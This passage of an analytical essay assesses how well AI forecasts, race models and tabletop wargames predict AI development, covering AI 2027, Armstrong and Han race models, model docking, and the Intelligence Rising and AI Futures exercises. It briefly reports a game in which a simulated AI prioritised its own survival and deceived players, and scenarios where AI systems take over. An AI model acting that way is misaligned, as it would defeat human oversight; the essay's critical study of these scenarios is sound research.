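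Finding a gap of this kind is informative and doesn't require a forecast of dates. But the author of a scenario also decides how everyone reacts, so a policy can fail because the author expects it to, or succeed because the author likes it. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they wrote the first ending of *AI 2027* without aiming for any particular result, then added the second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The second ending can suggest how things might go well, but it isn't evidence that they would, because it was written to show that outcome. In a tabletop exercise based on the scenario, participants make some of these decisions instead of the author.

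The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called AI 2027 masterful "as an exercise in rendering things vivid" but "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis, because it doesn't seriously examine any alternatives. Marcus also argued that each successive passage is less likely than the one before to come true on time. If a story contains twelve events and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 28 per cent chance of coming true. Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because each detail makes it easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

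The arithmetic applies to the story as a whole, however, and hardly anyone needs the whole story to come true. The corrected timelines model gave about a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, by any route. The particular route in *AI 2027*, with its named companies and monthly events, must be far less likely. A reader can accept the forecast and dismiss the detailed story, provided the author keeps the two separate.

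### Scenarios that start from other assumptions

One way to offset the vividness of a single scenario is to write several. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. Each has a year-by-year storyline and more than one possible ending, so that readers can see how assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different problems for governments. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, also has five. GO-Science picked six uncertainties that it thought would matter most and combined them in different ways. It left out any response by the British government so that officials could test policies against each scenario.

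Sets of scenarios like these are useful for finding policies that work across many futures, but they are much harder to prove wrong. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios, so almost any event would fit. *AI 2027* gives specific figures and dates, which critics can check against what happens.

A rival forecast can be just as specific. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt starts from the view that language models will stay limited and predicts that none of the scenario's more dramatic events will happen. Lunt also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI still won't be able to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction has already failed. Todd, whose scoring of forecasts appears below, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

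In the discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an *AI 2027* author agreed with most of Lunt's list as a median expectation and described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile prediction for speed. Most of the list therefore doesn't sharply distinguish the two views. The author also shared Lunt's doubts about scientific breakthroughs, so the results in mathematics count against both forecasters.

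### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*. The success of one scenario that people remember is also little evidence of how many others failed.

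*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider in autumn 2025, found events about a month behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project's less favourable assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule but put progress on the measurable ones at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, and giving all fifteen equal weight raises the mean to 75 per cent. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

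Outside comparisons favour the scenario more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected much slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate. It forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, Todd takes the overall pace from the scenario's own team, so the assessment is only partly independent.

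A high score doesn't by itself support the scenario's explanation that AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes explosive. The table groups some of the results by what they can test.

| Prediction | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Continuation of a trend |
| Coding time horizon follows the timelines model | 1.04 times the predicted pace | Mostly continuation of a trend |
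| 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent | Continuation of a trend |
| China pools its AI projects in 2026 | No sign of it by August | A guess about politics |
| Leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies | Partly the mechanism |
| AI speeds up AI research | Well behind the predicted pace | The mechanism |

The time horizon looks like the strongest result, but a year of data could hardly distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the horizon would reach 95 minutes a year later if it doubled every 4.5 months, or 115 minutes if each subsequent doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. According to Todd, the measured horizon had reached three hours by April 2026, ahead of both curves. A faster steady trend would explain that as well as an accelerating one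 would. The result also depends on which prediction one uses. The graph that the team had circulated with the scenario came from a separate formula, which contained a bug, and actual progress was only 0.66 times the pace on that curve.

Better benchmark scores have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because some think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree in this way, so a score they both expected gives neither a reason to change their mind.

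A company whose AI speeds up its research should pull away from its rivals, so a close race counts against the scenario's mechanism. It counts only slightly, because the speed-up in 2025 was probably too small to produce a visible lead. The speed-up of research tests the mechanism directly, and it received the lowest grade. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario begins. Its estimate of how quickly that help is growing had changed much less.

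In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. In its later study, they were between 4 and 20 per cent faster with AI, and METR thinks these figures are too low because the programmers who expected most from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast at coding. However, coding is only part of research, and the programmers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

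## Simulated agents competing to build AI

The companies in *AI 2027* race because its writers expected real companies to race. Game theorists who study racing instead specify what each competitor can do and what it could gain, then work out which behaviour follows. They can do this with algebra if the assumptions are simple enough. Otherwise, they simulate a population of competitors on a computer.

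### How much a leader can afford to be careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race with four rules.

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
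4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

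In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, a µ of 2, and capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9. If neither knows any capability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would also add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore keep safety at 1, and the risk of disaster is zero.

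If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level, s, at half that capability in equilibrium. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team would drop every precaution to win, which would give it a score of 0.9. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.6, equal to its lead in capability, which raises the risk to 40 per cent.

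The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Skimping on safety helps a team win because the third rule subtracts safety from the score, so reporting this as a finding restates the rule. With little further reasoning, the rules also imply that risk falls when capability counts for more (a higher µ) or when the teams dislike each other less.

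The effect of information is much harder to foresee. Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't adjust its precautions accordingly. But the last row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

Changing a model's structure can reverse its conclusion about whether information helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a new model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. The firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden. One plausible reason is that a firm will hold back only if it can see its rival doing the same, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and have nothing to monitor. A government deciding whether AI companies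 should disclose their capabilities would therefore reach opposite answers depending on which model it used.

### When the length of the race changes the advice

In evolutionary game theory, simulated competitors copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. A developer who takes precautions needs W rounds to finish. Developers earn a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Those who skip precautions avoid their cost and work s times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. They may also be caught and earn nothing that round.

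In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. The table shows what a developer earns per round if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, scaled so that two safe developers racing each other earn 1 each. A safe developer who races an unsafe one earns almost nothing.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
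| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

When unsafe development carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it spreads and leaves the developers better off. At 60 per cent it still spreads but leaves them worse off, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this middle range. At 90 per cent, safe development wins without regulation. The middle range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. When s is 1.5, as here, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. The upper boundary rises when more than two teams are racing, because a single team that cuts corners can beat the rest.

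The lower boundary depends on how the model counts earnings. It averages them per round, so a developer who finishes in two-thirds of the time earns one and a half times as much, as though another equally valuable race always followed. If developers compared total winnings from a single short race, two unsafe developers would always do worse than two safe ones, and the zone in which regulation does harm would disappear. The model also leaves out the public, so "better off" refers only to the developers.

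Changing only the length of the race can reverse which behaviour is better. Suppose the risk of a setback is 40 per cent, the chance of being caught is 10 per cent and the other parameters have Han and colleagues' usual values. In a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers earn about 51 units each per round, and two unsafe ones about 46. In a race of a million rounds, the prize hardly matters, so the safe developers earn only 1.0 each per round, while the unsafe ones earn 1.2. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in some long races.

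Part of that conclusion seems to rest on one entry in the printed payoff table. Some developers in the model are copycats, who start safe and then repeat their rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, a copycat is unsafe from the second round onwards, yet the table gives it no risk of a setback. With the table as printed, copycats in a long race outcompete unsafe developers once the risk exceeds about 25 per cent, even though developers would earn more by being unsafe until the risk reaches about 49 per cent. Adding the missing risk raises the 25 per cent threshold to about 49 per cent, so copycats would no longer hold back profitable risk-taking. If the simulations used the table as printed, this part of the conclusion is an artefact of the missing risk. Adding that risk barely changes the results for short races.

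A later paper by the group, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), also warns against regulating everything, reporting that punishing all unsafe development can reduce welfare in some short races by suppressing beneficial innovation.

### Who bears the disaster

In Han and colleagues' main model, the setback hits only the developer who took the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every firm. This difference affects whether danger can restrain a race.

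*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In a simplified case, a company expects its rival to release an AI with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which everyone would lose D. The company's expected loss is 0.1 × D whether it holds back or releases an equally risky system first, but releasing first also wins it the prize. Because the loss is the same either way, a larger D doesn't change the company's choice. But if the rival would also wait, holding back would avoid the loss, and a large enough D would stop the race.

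In Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful model, low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, because one concerns the size of the loss and the other how likely it is. Still, people who believe fear will slow the race and people who don't can each find a model that supports their view.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and claims novelty only for measuring its parts. It calculates separate effects for impatience, for imposing risk on others, and for the contest itself. This is a sensible use of such models, because the direction of the overall effect was never much in doubt.

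According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models of AI competition largely focus on winner-takes-all and arms-race scenarios, although companies could also share safety benchmarks, test each other's systems or pool exceptional profits. Agreement among these models may therefore come from a shared assumption, which is the weakness Orzack and Sober identified.

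### What people did in the same game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran a company competing against one rival. A safe move advanced the company one step, while an unsafe move advanced it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The leader at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was higher the more often the winner had made unsafe moves, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

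The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People whose maximum risk was 90 per cent played unsafe about as often as those whose maximum was 60 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead seemed to make players who had just played safe less likely to turn unsafe, but the result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for their first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113).

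Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment. With standard settings, copycats who open with an unsafe move dominate at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and copycats who open safely dominate at 90 per cent. Two copycats with the same opening move keep repeating it, so the model implies a large difference between groups that behaved alike in the experiment. The model fits best with much more noise, so that players copy success only weakly. A player would copy someone who earned 50 units more with a probability of 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by pure chance. The experiment supports the idea that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it gives little support to the thresholds on which the policy advice is based.

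### Docking one model with another

Before comparing a model with the world, modellers can check whether an independently written program gives the same results. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, called this "docking", after the joining of two spacecraft.

One of their models was Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which each cell of a grid is a village with five cultural features, such as dress or language, each with 15 possible values. The more features a village shares with a neighbour, the more likely it is to copy that neighbour. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Surprisingly, the number of separate cultures first rises and then falls as the grid grows.

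The other model was Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had designed for different purposes. They switched off its agents' movement and gave them Axelrod's rule for copying. The two models' results then matched statistically in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's program left an average of 16 cultures and Sugarscape left 9.

The team traced the gap to the order in which agents acted. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn before any agent had a second, while Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted once. The difference had seemed too small to remove, but when the team removed it, all twelve comparisons matched. The whole exercise took about 60 hours of work.

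Once the models agreed, the team could change one feature and be confident that it caused any difference in the results. Letting the agents move reduced the average number of cultures from about 21 to 1.1. Much of the diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depended on villages staying in place, an assumption that is more reasonable for villages than for people. Docking can't show whether either model describes real cultures.

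### A norm that survived a hundred generations

A related test is re-implementation, which means rewriting a published model from its description. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, did this for Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms. Each of the model's 20 agents can gain 3 points by cheating, which makes everyone else lose 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9. Agents differ in how readily they cheat and punish, and the successful ones leave more offspring.

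Axelrod found that punishing cheats was not enough to sustain honesty, so he added a "metanorm", under which agents can also punish those who fail to punish. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and honesty prevailed every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. Honesty still prevailed at generation 100 in almost every run, but it usually collapsed later.

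The collapse begins when almost nobody cheats. Agents who would never punish anyone then do as well as the rest, and their numbers can grow by chance. If cheating later returns, too few agents are left to punish it.

Small changes to the model also made honesty collapse much sooner, which matters because no society lasts a million generations. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the costs and fines for failing to punish by ten, honesty quickly collapsed. It also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, or when they chose the parents of the next generation by random contests between pairs. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 instead made honesty secure in almost every run, because regular cheating kept the punishers punishing. Galan and Izquierdo stress that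 Axelrod could not have done this much computing in 1986.

Han and colleagues' race model has the reverse problem. Its results are long-run averages for a population that keeps racing and imitating, but a handful of companies may race to build a transformative AI only once. So early generations, like those that misled Axelrod, might be the relevant ones here.

### The Artificial Anasazi

A model can also reproduce history for reasons that have little to do with its agents. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulated Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona, where ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples farmed maize until about 1300. Researchers had used tree rings, pollen and sediments to reconstruct how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. Archaeologists had estimated the number of households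 from the remains of houses.

Each agent is a household of five that needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store two years' supply. A household moves if its stores and expected harvest won't last the coming year, and leaves the valley if it finds no suitable plot. When a daughter grows up, she starts a new household.

An earlier version had produced far too many people, and changing the agents' settings to reduce the number made the population collapse too soon. The modellers therefore let households differ in their lifespan and fertility, and adjusted eight parameters until the simulated population matched the archaeological estimate as closely as possible. Six of these described the households, and the other two set the average harvest and how much harvests varied. The average harvest ended up at about 60 per cent of the reconstructed level.

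The simulated population then followed the estimate closely from 800 to 1300. It was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high just after 1100, but it rose and fell at about the right times, and settlements moved north as they had in reality. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, judged that the model reproduced the fluctuations fairly well. The main failure was that the simulated valley could still have fed a smaller population after about 1300, when the real one was empty. The modellers inferred that social reasons, or perhaps disease, had helped to drive out the last inhabitants.

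In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler calculation, which assumed that the population each year equalled the number of plots that could feed a household, the valley's carrying capacity. With the harvest adjusted in a similar way, the simple calculation fitted the record almost as well as the model. Janssen concluded that the model's fit depended on the two harvest parameters and that the households' behaviour improved it only modestly.

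The match is therefore good evidence that maize limited the valley's population, but weak evidence for the rules by which households moved and split. Axtell and colleagues had called differences between households crucial to the model's accuracy, but the best settings in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* give all households the same maximum age. Even the finding that people could have stayed after 1300 comes mainly from the reconstructed harvests. An AI race model that used real figures for chips and spending might likewise track AI progress because of those figures, so its designers should compare it with a version without competitors.

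### Matching several patterns, and forecasting new data

Many different models can reproduce a single pattern, such as a population curve. In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out pattern-oriented modelling, which requires one model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different scales. If a wrong model has a 30 per cent chance of matching any one pattern, it has only a 0.24 per cent chance of matching five independent ones. Real patterns are rarely independent, so the actual chance is higher, but matching several patterns by adjusting a few numbers is still much harder than matching one.

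Modellers tested three rules for how trout choose where to feed by comparing each with six patterns that biologists had observed, such as how trout respond to larger competitors. Only one rule, under which fish weigh future growth against the risk of dying, reproduced all six. For an AI race, the patterns might include the gaps between leading companies, the length of safety testing and whether companies cut testing after a rival's release.

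Forecasting data that the modellers haven't used is harder still. Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Cars Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch used national accounts, census data and business statistics to build an agent-based model of the Austrian economy that represents all its households and firms. They estimated it on data up to a given quarter, then forecast later quarters. Its forecasts of growth and other totals were competitive with those of standard economic models. This shows that a large agent-based model can predict data its designers didn't fit it to. But the agents in the Austrian model form expectations by extrapolating recent trends, so some of its accuracy may come from that rule, much as the Anasazi model's came from the harvests.

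### Which tests the race models have faced

Designers of AI race models have mostly tested them by varying their own assumptions. Han and colleagues changed the number of teams, the chance of being caught and who suffers from a setback, and reported which results still held. Other researchers have used Armstrong and colleagues' model to study profit-sharing, but they adopted its rules without testing them against those of a competing model.

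The 2026 experiment is the closest any of these models has come to being tested against human behaviour. One part resembled a genuine prediction. The researchers added a third group, with a maximum risk of only 10 per cent, because their model implied that people would behave more differently there. The contrast was larger, though not statistically significant after the first round. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, and the game left out any harm to outsiders.

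None of the race models described here has matched several patterns from the AI industry at once or forecast what companies would do next. Nobody appears to have docked two of them either, which means testing whether one model can reproduce the other's results, although that requires no data. A good first test would address the disagreement over whether information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Someone could give the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model repeated choices, then let each team know its own capability but not its rival's, and see which change reverses the result.

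## Strategy games with human players and an umpire

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people could only play safe or unsafe, and a program calculated the results. In a tabletop exercise, players can propose almost any move, so an umpire has to decide what it leads to. Players can therefore do things the designer never thought of, but the umpire's decisions have a large influence on every outcome.

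### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI, designed by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and the lessons from four years of running the exercise.

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, every team chooses two policy actions, anything from a visa programme to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep their choices secret afterwards.

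The game's "technology tree" sets out what research can lead to. Its two branches cover AI that models language and the world, and AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. The top level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game also tracks global stability and each team's budget, hard power, soft power and cyber power. Each team has its own winning conditions, but some outcomes make every team lose. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

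The scores guide the umpire but don't determine what a policy action achieves. If the American government tries to nationalise Microsoft, the umpire may demand a stability check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent a legal challenge by the company. The umpire then announces the result and narrates what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that umpires differed somewhat in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI.

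### Three umpires and seventeen forms

The findings come from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three people who umpired them also helped design the game and write the paper. Umpires were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, but they did so for only 17 games. To prepare the paper, each umpire reread their own forms and listed the patterns they had noticed. The three then grouped their lists in a discussion led by the fourth author, who had not umpired any games.

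The patterns are therefore mostly recollections, and few come with a count. Umpires are likely to remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended in a dull compromise. The three had also exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent umpires. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, including the risk that designers who umpire their own game will steer its story.

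Comparing results between umpires would have shown how large that risk was. The three umpires took part in 20, 19 and 15 games, some of them jointly. If American attempts at nationalisation usually succeeded under one umpire and failed under another, readers would know that the result depended on the umpire's ruling. With forms for all 43 games, a simple tally would have been enough.

### Where the twelve patterns come from

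Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns and, for most of them, name the rule or feature of the game involved. Readers can use this to estimate where each pattern came from, although several have more than one source.

| Pattern | Likely main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberattacks are widespread | Rules | Cyber power is a score, and the tree contains cyberweapons |
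| Several teams reach the most advanced AI together | Rules and umpire | Teams move simultaneously, and the umpire can introduce a breakthrough |
| Companies race and put off safety work | Rules and players | The victory conditions reward progress, but players decide when to work on safety |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Rules and players | Losing is costly and the game provides weapons, but players choose to use them |
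| Blocs form along national lines | Players | Nobody tells the teams to join forces |
| Taiwan comes up often but rarely decides the game | Players and umpire | Players raise it, and the umpire decides what a blockade does |
| Cooperation is hard without government intervention | Umpire and players | The umpire decides how hard nationalisation is, and players can break treaties |
| Governments react late and stability falls | Rules and players | The designers built in the lag, but players could have been more inventive |
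| Elections disrupt American strategy | Rules and players | The rules impose elections, and players decide what a new president does |
| Government and companies argue over autonomous weapons | Rules and players | The tree offers the weapons, and players disagree about building them |
| Teams hoard talent, data and chips | Rules | These raise a team's research score |
| Chip shortages slow AI without stopping it | Umpire | The umpire decides how much a shortage costs |

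The finding that teams hoard resources is almost a restatement of the rules. Research capacity helps a team move through the technology tree faster, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that states accumulate hard, soft and cyber power because each is a way to win. The finding that governments respond slowly is nearly as close to the rules, because the designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early.

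Some umpires' rulings have also been reported as findings. One reported pattern is that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West. The accompanying example describes umpires requiring extra checks when the American team tries to nationalise a company. The umpires held this view of American politics before the game began, although it may be a sensible one.

After some agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, the umpire secretly asks each party whether it will comply or defect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one party usually defects. This result needs a comparison with chance, like the random-play baseline for the two-lab game. If four parties answered by tossing coins, at least one would defect 94 per cent of the time. Even if each party complied nine times out of ten, about a third of four-party treaties would have a defector. Because the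 share of broken treaties depends heavily on how many parties sign, a count of individual answers would be a better measure of how trustworthy the players were.

Each team rolls dice separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe, so the danger grows when several teams finish together. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two teams and 51 per cent with three. The umpires write that "we should all find unacceptable" leaving humanity's survival to dice. Dice are a reasonable way to represent the designers' uncertainty about whether an AI would be safe. But because the designers chose to use dice, their effect on the game's ending is not evidence that luck would decide the real outcome.

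### What the players added

The umpires introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players usually ended up at the same table, planning their moves together. American companies also sided with their government, but they deceived it more often. The rules do not require any of this, so it shows what the players believed about the two countries. Most players were from Europe or North America, and their beliefs about Chinese companies may have been wrong.

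Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that when an election changed the party in power, even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. The umpires report that a change from a Democrat to a Republican tended to end badly for the world. If players cannot portray the new president well, that result may reflect their acting or their own politics more than what a real president would do.

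At the end of the games, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the umpire explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This was the most surprising behaviour in the games, since many players already knew about AI safety concerns and some might have been expected to wait.

Experienced wargamers would suspect that the format itself encourages aggressive play. Drawing on his experience as head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, Rubel (2006) explains in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality because no real lives are at stake and there is no tomorrow to prepare for after the last move. In games about the Cold War, American players often lost amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. A company team on the last turn of Intelligence Rising has a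 similar reason to gamble, since waiting may mean not winning. The umpires could test this by letting some groups believe that several turns remained.

Running the games also made the umpires much more worried that a race could lead to war, because they had so often seen the runner-up attack. But they had ruled on the moves that led to those attacks. An umpire who thinks such an attack is plausible will tend to let it work, and may find it even more plausible after twenty games. The umpires could learn from the players' decisions to attack, but not from the attacks' success, because that depended on their own rulings.

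### The comparison the makers left out

In 2023 the makers added a "policy tree", which reflected new research on how governments could regulate advanced AI. This large change to the permitted moves could help show why government players had lacked inventive policies. If players with the policy tree regulated earlier and stability held up, the old pattern would have come mostly from what the rules made easy. If they still acted late, there would be stronger evidence that the pattern didn't just come from the rules.

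Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the policy tree out of their analysis. This kept the 43 remaining games comparable, but it gave up the best available test of which patterns depended on the rules. Even a dozen games with the policy tree might have shown a large effect. For example, if 70 per cent of the 43 older games had ended in conflict but only 20 per cent of a dozen newer ones had, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But players in later years knew more about AI, so the fairest comparison would use games played under both sets of rules in the same period.

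In early, free-form versions of the game, the makers did try changing one structural assumption by adding teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly regulate it. These teams had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. This gives some support for using only four teams, but the result would also have depended on the makers' own judgement about what a small country or a campaign group could achieve.

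### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Another widely used game comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the game more than 30 times, for researchers at AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes about four hours and works best with 8 to 14 players.

The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers nothing later in the scenario to be anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

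Every game includes cyberattacks, unsurprisingly, because the story opens just after a successful one. Superintelligence also arrives often, and this follows from the rules almost as directly. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of these games. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players thought of that forecast. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, and in Adler's game they made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The umpire was a member of the *AI 2027* team.

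The players still decided much of what happened, including what governments did and whom the AI tried to deceive. But Adler points out that a person playing a superintelligence cannot think of everything a superintelligence would. The umpire can compensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed, but then has to judge how much better a superintelligence's plan would have been. Another participant wondered whether real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the games, where the AI had gained influence over people early on.

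Umpires also have little time. Someone who had played both this game and a much shorter one felt they had learned about as much from each. In both, they wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, but the umpire had to rule quickly. Quick rulings are least reliable for unusual plans, which the umpire has not thought about beforehand, even though those plans are the most likely to teach the organisers something.

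The organisers have changed the starting conditions between some games. In one game, a capable American government was deeply worried about AI and negotiated an international pause, and humanity won easily. When China was the capable and worried government instead, the AI systems won easily. One participant thought China had too little computing power and influence to offer the United States a deal worth accepting. This is a useful hypothesis about bargaining that the organisers could not have got from either game alone. But they ran each version only once, and one organiser thought the players representing China could have been bolder.

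### A loop between the scenario and the games

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that about 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, though the project's website elsewhere gives the number as more than a dozen. The finished scenario then supplied the starting point and the pace of AI progress for later games. If those later games produce a race, the result partly reflects expectations that came into the scenario from the earlier games and the people who ran them.

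Other organisations have since used the format. In September 2025, Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* brought together 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement in Warsaw. The organisers had first run the AI Futures exercise unchanged, then written a new scenario, set in 2029, in which China exports AI-run chicken farming to Africa. All the runs moved towards conflict between the United States and China, and one participant found it striking that both animal welfare games had ended that way.

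The repetition is less striking because the games are not independent. The animal welfare game grew out of the AI Futures exercise, had help from two members of the AI Futures Project, and kept rival governments and AI companies among its main roles. Contrary Research built another game in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, with an AI as umpire. A reader who counts all of these as separate confirmations would count some of the same assumptions several times.

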